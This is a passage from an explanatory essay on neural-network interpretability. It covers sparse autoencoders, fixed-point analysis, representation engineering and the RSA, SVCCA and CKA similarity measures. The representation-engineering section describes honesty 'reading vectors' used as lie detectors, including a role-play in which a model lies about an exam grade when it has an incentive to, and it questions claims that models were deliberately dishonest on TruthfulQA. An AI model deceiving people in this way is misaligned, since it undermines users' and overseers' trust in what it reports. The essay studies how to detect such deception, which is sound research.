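The original type of SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. The researchers could get stability without losing accuracy by collecting features from many runs and using those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. This requires training many SAEs to get one good one, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

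The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in arbitrary directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because each SAE covered the plane with a different set of directions. The researchers caution that this is a possible cause of instability in real models, and that not every unstable feature need arise this way.

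Researchers are still working out what makes features reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relates a feature's stability to how crowded its neighbourhood is.

### Interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing

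Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce features with plausible automatic explanations, even though these networks have learned nothing about language. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same with a random version of GPT-2. They call this test a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon.

Bricken's group had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their trained model, and had found the results reassuring. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of a topic, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an automatic test may give a high score to an explanation like "responds to the word 'file'", which is accurate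 but describes a property of the text that a random network passes along.

Reproducibility distinguished the trained network from the random one much better than interpretable labels did. The share of features that reappeared across runs was much lower in the random network. An interpretable label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something, but the evidence is considerably stronger when the labeled feature also reappears across runs.

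### Comparisons with simpler tools

If SAEs find the variables that a model uses, their features should be useful for detecting what the model knows and for changing what it does. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection in 2025 on 113 datasets. They compared classifiers that used SAE features with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. They included conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

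In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe did better than classifiers built on SAE features, particularly on kinds of requests not in the training data. The researchers announced that they would give SAE research a lower priority, which was notable because the same group had published Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs, the year before.

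In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent text that leaves out the concept scores zero. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt did best.

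Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that the benchmark had used poor labels, which language models had written from texts that activated each feature. They instead matched features to the tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions.

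Their result suggests that AxBench partly measured bad labels. But the new procedure needs labelled data, and the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't. It also discards features that seem unlikely to steer well, then keeps only the 50 best matches between features and labels. The dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

A better defence is that these comparisons with probes test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe can only find what its training labels describe, and nobody would have labelled base64 strings according to whether they contained ordinary text. An SAE can reveal something the researcher had not thought of, and a probe can then test it. The comparisons are still evidence against the hope that SAE features are the model's own variables, because a classifier built on those variables should have had an advantage, at least when data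 was scarce or unfamiliar.

By 2026, few researchers treated an SAE's dictionary as a list of a model's true features. Hu and colleagues call SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms because the activations can be decomposed in more than one way. They suggest that the subspaces may be more stable to study. In 2025, Anthropic moved on to related networks that imitate a layer's computation as well as its activations, and used them to trace circuits.

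### What takes the place of the cortex?

Olshausen and Field trained their dictionary on photographs and compared it with recordings from the cortex, which they had not used in training. An SAE trains on the activations of the network it is meant to explain, so reconstructing them well is not an independent test.

As a substitute, interpretability researchers can test the method on artificial data with known features, as Olshausen and Field also did, but this only shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. They can also ask people or language models whether the features make sense, but features from random networks can pass that test too.

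Researchers can also look for the same features in a second network. Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model from a different starting point and compared the two models' features by their activity on the same text. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units. But the models had the same architecture and training data, and Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Similar features have turned up in other models, though some of the agreement could come from shared biases in the method or shared patterns in the text.

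The closest counterpart to the cortical recordings is probably the effect of features on the model's output, which SAE training never uses. If a feature that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic more likely, two separate sources of evidence support the same interpretation. This test can identify a dictionary that merely describes the text, but it is less useful for choosing between good dictionaries. For example, the single base64 feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary and the three in the next size up all make base64 text more likely, so the test does not favour either dictionary.

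## Can a network be understood from the geometry of its activity rather than from its parts?

Sparse autoencoders replace units with learned directions, but the resulting explanation is still a list of parts, which some neuroscientists think is the wrong kind of explanation for thought. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two views. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by nerve cells and their connections, and the *Sherringtonian* view seeks the same kind of explanation for cognition. The *Hopfieldian* view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of its units. On this view, a population's activity is a point in a space, representations are regions of the space, and cognition is movement within or between such spaces.

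Both views hold that single neurons and populations matter. A Sherringtonian can accept the population vector for reaching, but would explain it by what each cell contributes and how the cells connect. A Hopfieldian would reply that an experimenter could record a different sample of cells and find much the same path through the space of population activity, so the identity of the cells can't be the main explanation. On this view, the wiring explains why the space has its shape, which is a separate question.

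Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition, though not for reflexes. One of their main examples is the 2013 prefrontal study in which dimensionality fell when monkeys made mistakes. They also argue that their view covers more systems, because any circuit's activity can also be described as a point moving through a space. But a description that fits every network can't by itself explain what a particular one does, so someone still has to work out what the movement computes.

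### Looking for the places where a network stands still

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed how to do this for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. If *x* is the list of all the units' activities, the network follows a rule of the form

rate of change of *x* = *F*(*x*).

*F* is usually too complicated to understand as a whole, but it is approximately linear near a fixed point, where *F*(*x*) = 0 and the state does not change. A small displacement δ from such a point changes at a rate of approximately *F*′δ, where *F*′ is the matrix of slopes of *F* at that point. The movement therefore splits into separate patterns that each grow, shrink or oscillate. If every displacement shrinks, the point is an attractor and can store a memory. If displacements shrink in most directions but grow in one or a few, the point is a saddle and can send the network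 towards one of two outcomes.

Simply running a network will find attractors but not saddles, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak instead started from many states that the network visits during its task and searched for nearby points that minimise

*q*(*x*) = ½|*F*(*x*)|²,

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at every fixed point, including the saddles. Points where *q* is small but not zero are also useful, because the state may drift away from them so slowly that it hardly moves before the task is over.

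One of their examples has just two variables:

rate of change of *x*₁ = (1 − *x*₁²)*x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = *x*₁/2 − *x*₂

Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The outer two points are attractors. At (0, 0), the matrix of slopes has one positive eigenvalue, about 0.37, and one negative, about −1.37, so the point is a saddle, where displacements grow along one direction and shrink along another. States slightly to one side of it end up at (1, ½), and those slightly to the other side end up at (−1, −½). The system can therefore store one of two values, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the states that lead to each.

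Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to hold three memories, each either +1 or −1. A brief pulse on one of three inputs set the corresponding memory, and the other two had to stay the same. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of memories. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and the rest were saddles with one unstable direction.

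To check whether the network used the saddles, the researchers varied the strength of a pulse that normally switched a memory, from zero to its normal level. As the pulse got stronger, the network's state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than a picture of the fixed points because it shows the saddle's role in the switch.

Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, so it needed to remember two numbers. It stored both as the position of its state on a sheet of slow points. The researchers then replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each slow point. This replacement stored each new number accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) but was worse at keeping the previous one (0.074).

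Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and warned that their method might not help with more complicated ones. The method also requires *F*, which contains every weight in the network. So in this case the geometry summarises what the parts do together, and finding it required knowing the parts.

### How a monkey ignores what it sees

Nobody knows *F* for a monkey's brain. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues therefore trained an artificial network on the same task as their monkeys and compared the two.

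*Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes a task in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots and reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on the context. The display was noisy, so they had to accumulate evidence over time. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to both motion and colour, so the irrelevant information was not blocked before it got there, but only the relevant information accumulated and had a lasting effect.

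A small linear system shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the evidence accumulated so far, and let *m* and *c* be the current signals for motion and colour:

rate of change of *p* = *am* + *bc*

rate of change of *m* = −*m*

rate of change of *c* = −*c*

If a burst of motion sets *m* to 1, *p* has risen by *a* by the time the signal fades to zero. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the system accumulates motion and ignores colour. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, it does the opposite. In both cases a decoder could read both signals while they last. Once both have faded, *p* stays where it is, so the fixed points form a line, called a line attractor.

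A nonlinear network can switch between these two settings without changing its weights. The context signal moves the state to a region where the units' response functions have different slopes, so the linear approximation there has a different *a* and *b*. Mante and colleagues found such a mechanism in their trained network. Because the network also reproduced the monkeys' population activity, they proposed that the prefrontal cortex selects and accumulates evidence in a single process.

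However, a network can resemble a brain and still work differently. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fits linear models directly to prefrontal recordings from monkeys and finds two mechanisms that fit the data equally well. In one, the context changes the recurrent dynamics, as in the example. In the other, the context slightly changes the inputs, so part of the selection would happen outside the prefrontal cortex.

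*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* disputes the account of artificial networks too, reporting that networks trained on such tasks do use inhibition to suppress irrelevant signals. Earlier analyses had looked for separate directions that best correlated with each task variable. Such directions can show that a signal is present, but not how the variables act on one another. The brain may also solve such tasks in more than one way. In the experiment reported in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, the medial prefrontal cortex encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one.

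### From brain scans to representation engineering

The fixed-point method doesn't transfer easily to today's language models. A recurrent network applies the same rule repeatedly, but a transformer's layers have different weights, so there is no single *F* to set to zero. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) nevertheless applied the Hopfieldian view to language models in *Representation Engineering*. They cite Barack and Krakauer, describe mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian, and propose to start from a model's representations of things like honesty and power. They modelled their procedure on brain imaging and called it linear artificial tomography.

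To find a direction for honesty, researchers give a model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and record a layer's activations each time. Suppose the layer has two units. The first statement gives (3, 1) with the honest instruction and (1, 2) with the dishonest one, and the second gives (6, 4) and (4, 5). The difference is (2, −1) both times, so the subtraction has removed the part of the activations that depends on the statement's content.

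With real activations the differences vary, so Zou and colleagues take their first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. Principal components analysis usually starts by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences share if they all pointed the same way. To avoid this, the researchers reverse the sign of every second difference. They call this component a reading vector. In the example it is (0.89, −0.45), after scaling to length 1.

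To read honesty from an activation, they multiply it by the reading vector, unit by unit, and add up the products. The honest activations score 2.24 and 3.58, and the dishonest ones 0 and 1.34. A threshold of 1.8 separates them, but the second statement scores 1.34 higher than the first under either instruction, so a third statement could easily be misclassified. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations. Adding 2.24 times the vector to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the activation for the honest instruction.

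The honesty vector identified which instruction a model had received with more than 90 per cent accuracy. This doesn't show that it measures honesty, because the two prompts also differ in other ways, including that one mentions dishonesty. Zou and colleagues therefore also tested it as a detector in situations with no such instruction. In one, a model played a student who could lie about an exam grade, and the detector responded more strongly when the model had a greater incentive to lie. However, it also responded when the model only discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and Zou and colleagues concede that it may not reliably track intent.

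### What the directions could and couldn't do

The best-known results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, a 2023 model family. Taking each model's most probable answer gave an average accuracy of 32.3 per cent. Choosing answers by a truthfulness direction instead gave between 56.8 and 60.7 per cent, depending on which examples the researchers used to find the direction. Asking the models to rate the truthfulness of each answer gave 47.2 per cent, though for the middle-sized model self-rating slightly outperformed one of the three directions. The researchers used some labelled examples to choose the layer and to determine which end of the direction meant "true", although they call the method unsupervised.

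The paper's conclusion that the models often knew the right answer and were dishonest seems too strong. The standard score measures which answer is the most probable text, and many people write common misconceptions. The direction shows that the activations contain information about which answer is true, but not that the model believed one thing and chose to say another.

They also tried to make the models more truthful by changing their activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two smaller models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters:

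| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Add a fixed reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Add a new difference for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Train the model to imitate such differences | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The third method runs the model on every question with a request for a truthful answer and again with a request for an untruthful one, then adds the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own. This takes more than three times as much computation. The widely quoted gain of 18.1 percentage points comes from this method. Adding a single fixed direction gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points, so the idea that honesty is one direction in activation space explains rather little of the improvement.

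The researchers found that asking the models to be truthful did not help. That result doesn't seem to hold for steering in general, since prompting did best on AxBench.

Steering can still have specific effects. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe experiments in which researchers gave a model the word "good", then added one vector to get "bad" and another to get "bueno". The same vectors worked in other contexts, which suggests that the model represents "opposite of" and "in Spanish" as consistent directions. Serre and Pavlick propose looking for similar directions in recordings from human brains.

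In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described directions in a model's activity for emotion concepts, including joy, anger and calm. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* recounts that these directions represent the emotion that matters at the current point in the text, not any one person's lasting mood. The "loving" direction becomes more active just as the assistant's reply begins, whatever emotion the user has expressed. Adjusting such directions changes the model's behaviour.

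Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the assistant's activity, and they say their findings don't imply that a model feels anything. The essay goes further, concluding that the model has no feelings of its own. The model can still keep track of who feels what in a conversation. Perhaps it looks this up in earlier parts of the text when needed, and a map of the directions active at one moment would not show that lookup.

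### Does the geometry explain anything?

Steering is at least an answer to the objection that these directions are mere correlations. Zou and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for someone. They tested whether each direction could classify situations, whether adding it changed the text the model wrote, and whether removing it made classification worse.

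The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, classified situations best but had almost no effect on the text. A direction based on the difference between two prompts did well at classification and steering, but removing it had no noticeable effect. The difference between the average activations for good and bad situations did best across the three tests of classification, steering and removal. Testing only classification would have led to choosing a direction that the model barely uses.

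Even a direction that passes all three tests may tell us little about how the model works. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If adding a direction makes a model more honest, the direction is causally relevant, but it might carry the model's judgement of what is true, its readiness to say so, or just the style in which honest people write. These accounts differ on which later computations should change and which should stay the same, so researchers have to test those predictions to tell them apart.

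Representation engineering also leaves out half of the view it borrows. Barack and Krakauer insist that an explanation must identify both what representations are and how they change, but a reading vector identifies only a representation. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) tries to account for the change by describing a model's step-by-step reasoning as movement between representation spaces. But it keeps only the first principal component in each layer, so each "space" is a line, and it is hard to see how movement between a few lines could capture much of an argument.

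Zou and colleagues argue that circuits are unlikely to explain networks fully, even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. That robustness is weak evidence against circuit explanations, since a circuit with redundant components would also keep working.

The recurrent networks are a better case for geometry. Sussillo and Barak could identify the states that stored the memories, predict what a weaker pulse would do, and rebuild much of a network's behaviour from its slow points. By most standards, that explains the network without mentioning any individual unit. In the monkey recordings, however, two different mechanisms fit the same activity, and researchers would need the weights to tell them apart.

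Experiments can sometimes make up for missing weights. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of the brain's motor planning area predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Recordings of undisturbed activity, however precise, could not have revealed this.

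## How do RSA, SVCCA and CKA compare two networks?

Mante's group supported their account of the prefrontal cortex partly by showing that a trained network's activity resembled activity in the monkeys' brains. Testing a claim like this requires a way to measure resemblance, and comparing the two systems neuron by neuron doesn't work. If someone trains the same artificial network twice from different random weights, the fifth unit of a layer in one copy has no particular relation to the fifth unit in the other. Networks of different designs may not have the same number of units.

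*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 attempt by Li and colleagues to pair the units of two networks by how well their responses correlate. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of units in one network that could reproduce the responses of a group in another. The largest matching groups they found in the middle layers were very small.

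The two systems can, however, receive the same inputs. Each system's responses then form a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. All the methods below depend on the rows corresponding between the two tables, since the columns don't.

### Comparing distances instead of neurons

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (*Representational similarity analysis*, 2008) wanted to test computational models of the brain against recordings. This normally requires deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. RSA avoids this decision by first making comparisons within each system.

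For each pair of inputs, the researcher measures how different the system's two responses are. A common measure is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two responses across units. It is 0 if the responses rise and fall together from unit to unit, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite. These numbers fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for every input. The researcher then builds a second matrix for the other system and correlates the matching entries.

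The idea comes from psychology. Shepard and Chipman suggested in 1970 that the relations between mental representations might mirror the relations between the objects they represent, even if no single representation resembles its object. Edelman and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to brain scans in 1998.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind between species in 2008, the same year as the method. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, they compared responses to 92 photographs of isolated objects, including faces, animals, fruit and tools. They used recordings of 674 single neurons from two monkeys and 316 voxels (blocks of tissue about 2 millimetres across) from brain scans of four people. Both sets of data came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is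 important for recognising objects.

The 92 images form 4,186 pairs, and the dissimilarities in monkeys correlated with those in humans at 0.49. Each image belongs to 91 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. The researchers instead shuffled the image labels 10,000 times to see what correlations would arise by chance, and 0.49 was far above them. In both species, the responses formed one cluster for animate things and another for inanimate ones, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies within the animate cluster.

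These shared categories could not explain the whole correlation, because it was still 0.51 among the animate images alone. It was much weaker among the inanimate images, at 0.20, and absent among human faces, at −0.05. There were only 12 human faces, so this might be due to a lack of data, or monkeys and people might distinguish individual faces differently. The two species were least consistent in how they represented an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human participants had called ambiguous.

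In the human scans, dissimilarities in the inferior temporal cortex also correlated at 0.38 with those in early visual cortex, presumably because objects of similar shape produce similar responses in both. But the early areas hardly separated animate from inanimate things, which was the most prominent division in the inferior temporal cortex. Two representations can therefore differ in their main feature and still have a correlation not far below the 0.49 found between species.

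RSA ignores much about individual neurons, but a full set of distances still determines the shape of a cloud of points, leaving open only its position, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a linear decoder uses one projection of this shape, whereas the distance matrix determines what information any linear projection could provide. This holds only after a correction that makes the noise equally strong in every direction.

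### The move to artificial networks

Kriegeskorte's group included computer models from the start. In the cross-species study, they built matrices for the raw images, simple silhouettes, a model of early visual cortex and a more elaborate model of intermediate visual areas. None reproduced the clusters in the inferior temporal cortex. Laakso and Cottrell had published a similar analysis of neural networks in 2000, so researchers were using similarity matrices on artificial networks slightly before the name RSA appeared.

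By 2014, several groups were comparing trained image classifiers with the visual cortex. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provided software for comparing brains, models and behaviour. A 2018 review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, recommended also using RSA to compare two artificial networks, along with a technique that originated outside neuroscience.

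### Finding the directions that two layers share

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. In its application to networks, a researcher looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in another that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. With *X* and *Y* for the two tables of responses, the first canonical correlation is

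ρ₁ = the highest possible correlation between *Xa* and *Yb*,

where *a* and *b* are lists of weights, one for each unit. The second canonical correlation is the highest that remains when the new sums must be uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left.

Suppose one layer's two units compute *l* and *r*, the brightness of the left and right pixels of a two-pixel image, and another layer's units compute *l* − *r* and *l* + *r*, with no ReLU. If the two pixels vary independently and by the same amount, no unit in one layer correlates above about 0.71 with any unit in the other. But adding the second layer's units and halving the result gives *l*, and subtracting *l* − *r* from *l* + *r* and halving the result gives *r*. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, which correctly indicates that the layers carry the same information.

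CCA gives one correlation for each direction, so researchers need a way to summarise them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the average and the average of the squares as the standard choices. Both weight all directions equally, even those along which activations barely vary. Suppose two layers of 100 units each have 10 high-variance directions that match perfectly and 90 low-variance directions that contain unrelated noise. With many inputs, the average canonical correlation is only about 0.1.

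*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) added a step to deal with this. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first uses a singular value decomposition to find each layer's directions of greatest variation, and keeps just enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variance. It then applies CCA to these directions and averages the resulting correlations. In the example, if the 10 strong directions account for 99 per cent of the variance, SVCCA discards the noise and the score rises to 1.

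### What SVCCA revealed about training

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of a network during training with all its layers at the end. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones. Based on this, the researchers proposed freeze training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. In their experiments, it saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

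They also tested whether the shared directions mattered to the network. They trained two networks from different starting points, used SVCCA to find the directions that a layer of 512 units shared with its counterpart, and removed everything else from the layer's output. With only 25 directions left, the network was nearly as accurate as before, without any retraining. When they kept single units instead, either random or the most active, they needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy. Even 100 well-chosen units could not preserve what the first 20 directions preserved, so these directions were spread over many units.

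This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it concerns the network's behaviour. However, both baselines consisted of single units. The layer's own directions of greatest variation might have done just as well as the directions it shared with a second network. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how few dimensions the task needs than of what the networks have in common.

### Giving more weight to the directions that matter

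In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after a network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that had converged most by the middle of training stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had converged least kept drifting, which suggests that the drifting directions were mostly noise.

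Their solution was to replace the plain average with a weighted one:

similarity = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ⟩|.

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of the *i*th canonical direction's values across the inputs, *z*ⱼ is the list of unit *j*'s responses, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A direction that accounts for more of the units' activity gets more weight. If two directions have correlations of 1 and 0.2, and the first has nine times the weight of the second, the score is 0.92, compared with a plain average of 0.6. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so comparing A with B can give a different score from comparing B with A.

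On artificial data with a known mixture of signal and noise, the weighted score stayed nearly constant as the share of noise grew, the plain average fell sharply, and SVCCA lay in between. The researchers then trained five networks on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and five on shuffled labels, using the same shuffled labels each time. The early layers of all ten were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than those trained on shuffled labels did. The networks trained on shuffled labels, which had to memorise them, were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels, so each seems to have memorised them in its own way.

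Wider networks also converged to more similar representations. Across these networks, the correlation between accuracy on new images and the distance between representations was −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without any test data. But greater width could produce both higher accuracy and greater similarity, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity would predict accuracy among networks of the same width.

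The same group also compared 200 networks with the same design but different learning rates, which set how large each adjustment is during training. The networks fell into five clusters that largely followed the learning rate. These clusters almost perfectly matched the ones Morcos's earlier study found by removing units, which is reassuring because the two methods measure quite different things.

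The researchers also applied the method to small recurrent language models and again found that layers closer to the input settled first. In a deeper model, the pattern changed noticeably when they used the plain average of the correlations instead of the weighted one, so findings about the order in which layers learn can depend on the choice of average.

### Comparing similarity matrices with CKA

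Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure without canonical directions. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where *X* and *Y* are again the tables of responses, after subtraction of each column's average. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer of two units responds to three inputs with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each unit's average response is already zero. *X*ᵀ*X* has the entries 2, 1, 1 and 2, so its norm is √10. If a second network's responses are the same points rotated by 90 degrees, ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² is 10 and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is √10, so CKA is 10/(√10 × √10) = 1.

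Suppose the second network's first unit responds ten times as strongly, giving (10, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, −1). The entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* are 20, 10, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 505. The norm of *Y*ᵀ*Y* is √40,204, or about 200.5, so CKA falls to 505/(3.16 × 200.5), or about 0.80. Every canonical correlation is still 1, because giving the first unit one-tenth the weight cancels the stretch.

The table adds a third case and gives the RSA result for all three. RSA here uses straight-line distances because, with only two units, 1 − *r* can only be 0 or 2.

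| Second network's responses | CKA | Canonical correlations | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (1, −1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Stretched: (10, 0), (0, 1), (−10, −1) | 0.80 | 1 and 1 | 0.51 |
| Rearranged: (5, 1), (−5, 1), (0, −2) | 0.43 | 1 and 1 | −1 |

The first two inputs are the most similar pair in the original network and the least similar pair in the rearranged one. RSA gives the lowest possible score, CKA gives a middling one, and canonical correlation shows no difference.

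### When dimensions outnumber examples

Canonical correlation fails in the last row because there are too few inputs. Three responses that average to zero lie in a plane, and an invertible linear map (one that another linear map can undo) can turn any triangle of such points into any other. A measure that is unaffected by these maps therefore cannot distinguish the triangles.

Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the responses are, if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and its responses to those inputs are linearly independent. Canonical correlation is one such measure. Some image networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set, so a meaningful comparison with these measures could require more images than the network trained on.

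The problem begins well before that limit. Two unrelated layers of 100 units with random responses to 200 inputs have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.5. SVCCA's first step helps by reducing the number of dimensions, but only if a few directions hold nearly all the variance.

### What each measure treats as irrelevant

All these measures ignore some differences on purpose, and each choice rests on an assumption about networks.

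Anyone who uses a measure that ignores rotation assumes that no unit has a special role. Kornblith and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the order of the units is arbitrary, and that networks with suitably random starting weights learn equally well from rotated activations. But when Bau's group rotated a layer of AlexNet, most concepts that had been detected by individual units no longer were. CKA would give the original and rotated layers a score of 1, so its score doesn't show whether two networks are equally easy to interpret unit by unit. RSA also ignores rotation if it uses straight-line distances. If it uses 1 − *r*, it doesn't quite ignore rotation, because a correlation across units subtracts each response's average over the units, and rotation changes that average.

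A measure that ignores every invertible linear map also assumes that the relative strength of different directions doesn't matter. Raghu and colleagues had a good reason to ignore these maps, since changing the next layer's weights could undo any of them and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that strength matters to learning, because training by small adjustments learns the strongest directions first. They also found that networks with different starting points develop similar strong directions, which a measure that ignores strength can't detect.

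CKA rests on the opposite assumption, that a direction matters in proportion to how much the activity varies along it. In the stretched example, the first unit dominates the score because its numbers are larger. But a direction along which activity varies little could still be essential to the network's output. Later work on the failures of these scores, some of it relevant to AI safety, exploits this weakness.

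### How much of this is neuroscience?

CKA and RSA both compare networks using the similarities between their responses to different inputs. Each entry of the matrix *XX*ᵀ measures the similarity between two inputs by multiplying the responses to them unit by unit and adding up the products. In the stretched example, multiplying the matching entries of *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ and adding up the results gives 505, which equals ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖². The two quantities are always equal, so linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, each treated as one long list. RSA usually works with dissimilarities, leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, and subtracts the mean before comparing the lists, which is why the two methods give different scores in the table.

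Kornblith and colleagues write that the neuroscience literature on RSA inspired them, and they call comparing the similarity structures their key insight. But the formula came from machine learning, where researchers developed kernel alignment between 2002 and 2012 to choose kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two examples. Linear CKA equals both the RV coefficient, which the statisticians Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and a coefficient that Tucker devised in 1951 to compare factor analyses.

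Of the methods described here, only RSA came from neuroscience. Machine learning researchers built SVCCA and its weighted successor from standard tools in statistics and linear algebra. Raghu and colleagues do mention a precedent from neuroscience, in which Sussillo and others used CCA in 2015 to compare a model's activity with brain recordings.

### A test with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a problem whose right answer they knew in advance. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one in the same position. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

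They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, with 12 sublayers to choose from. The transformer scores depend on where within a sublayer the researchers took the activations, so the table gives the range across four such places. All figures are percentages of layers matched correctly.

| Measure | Image classifier | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
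| CCA, average of squares | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, average | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, average of squares | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

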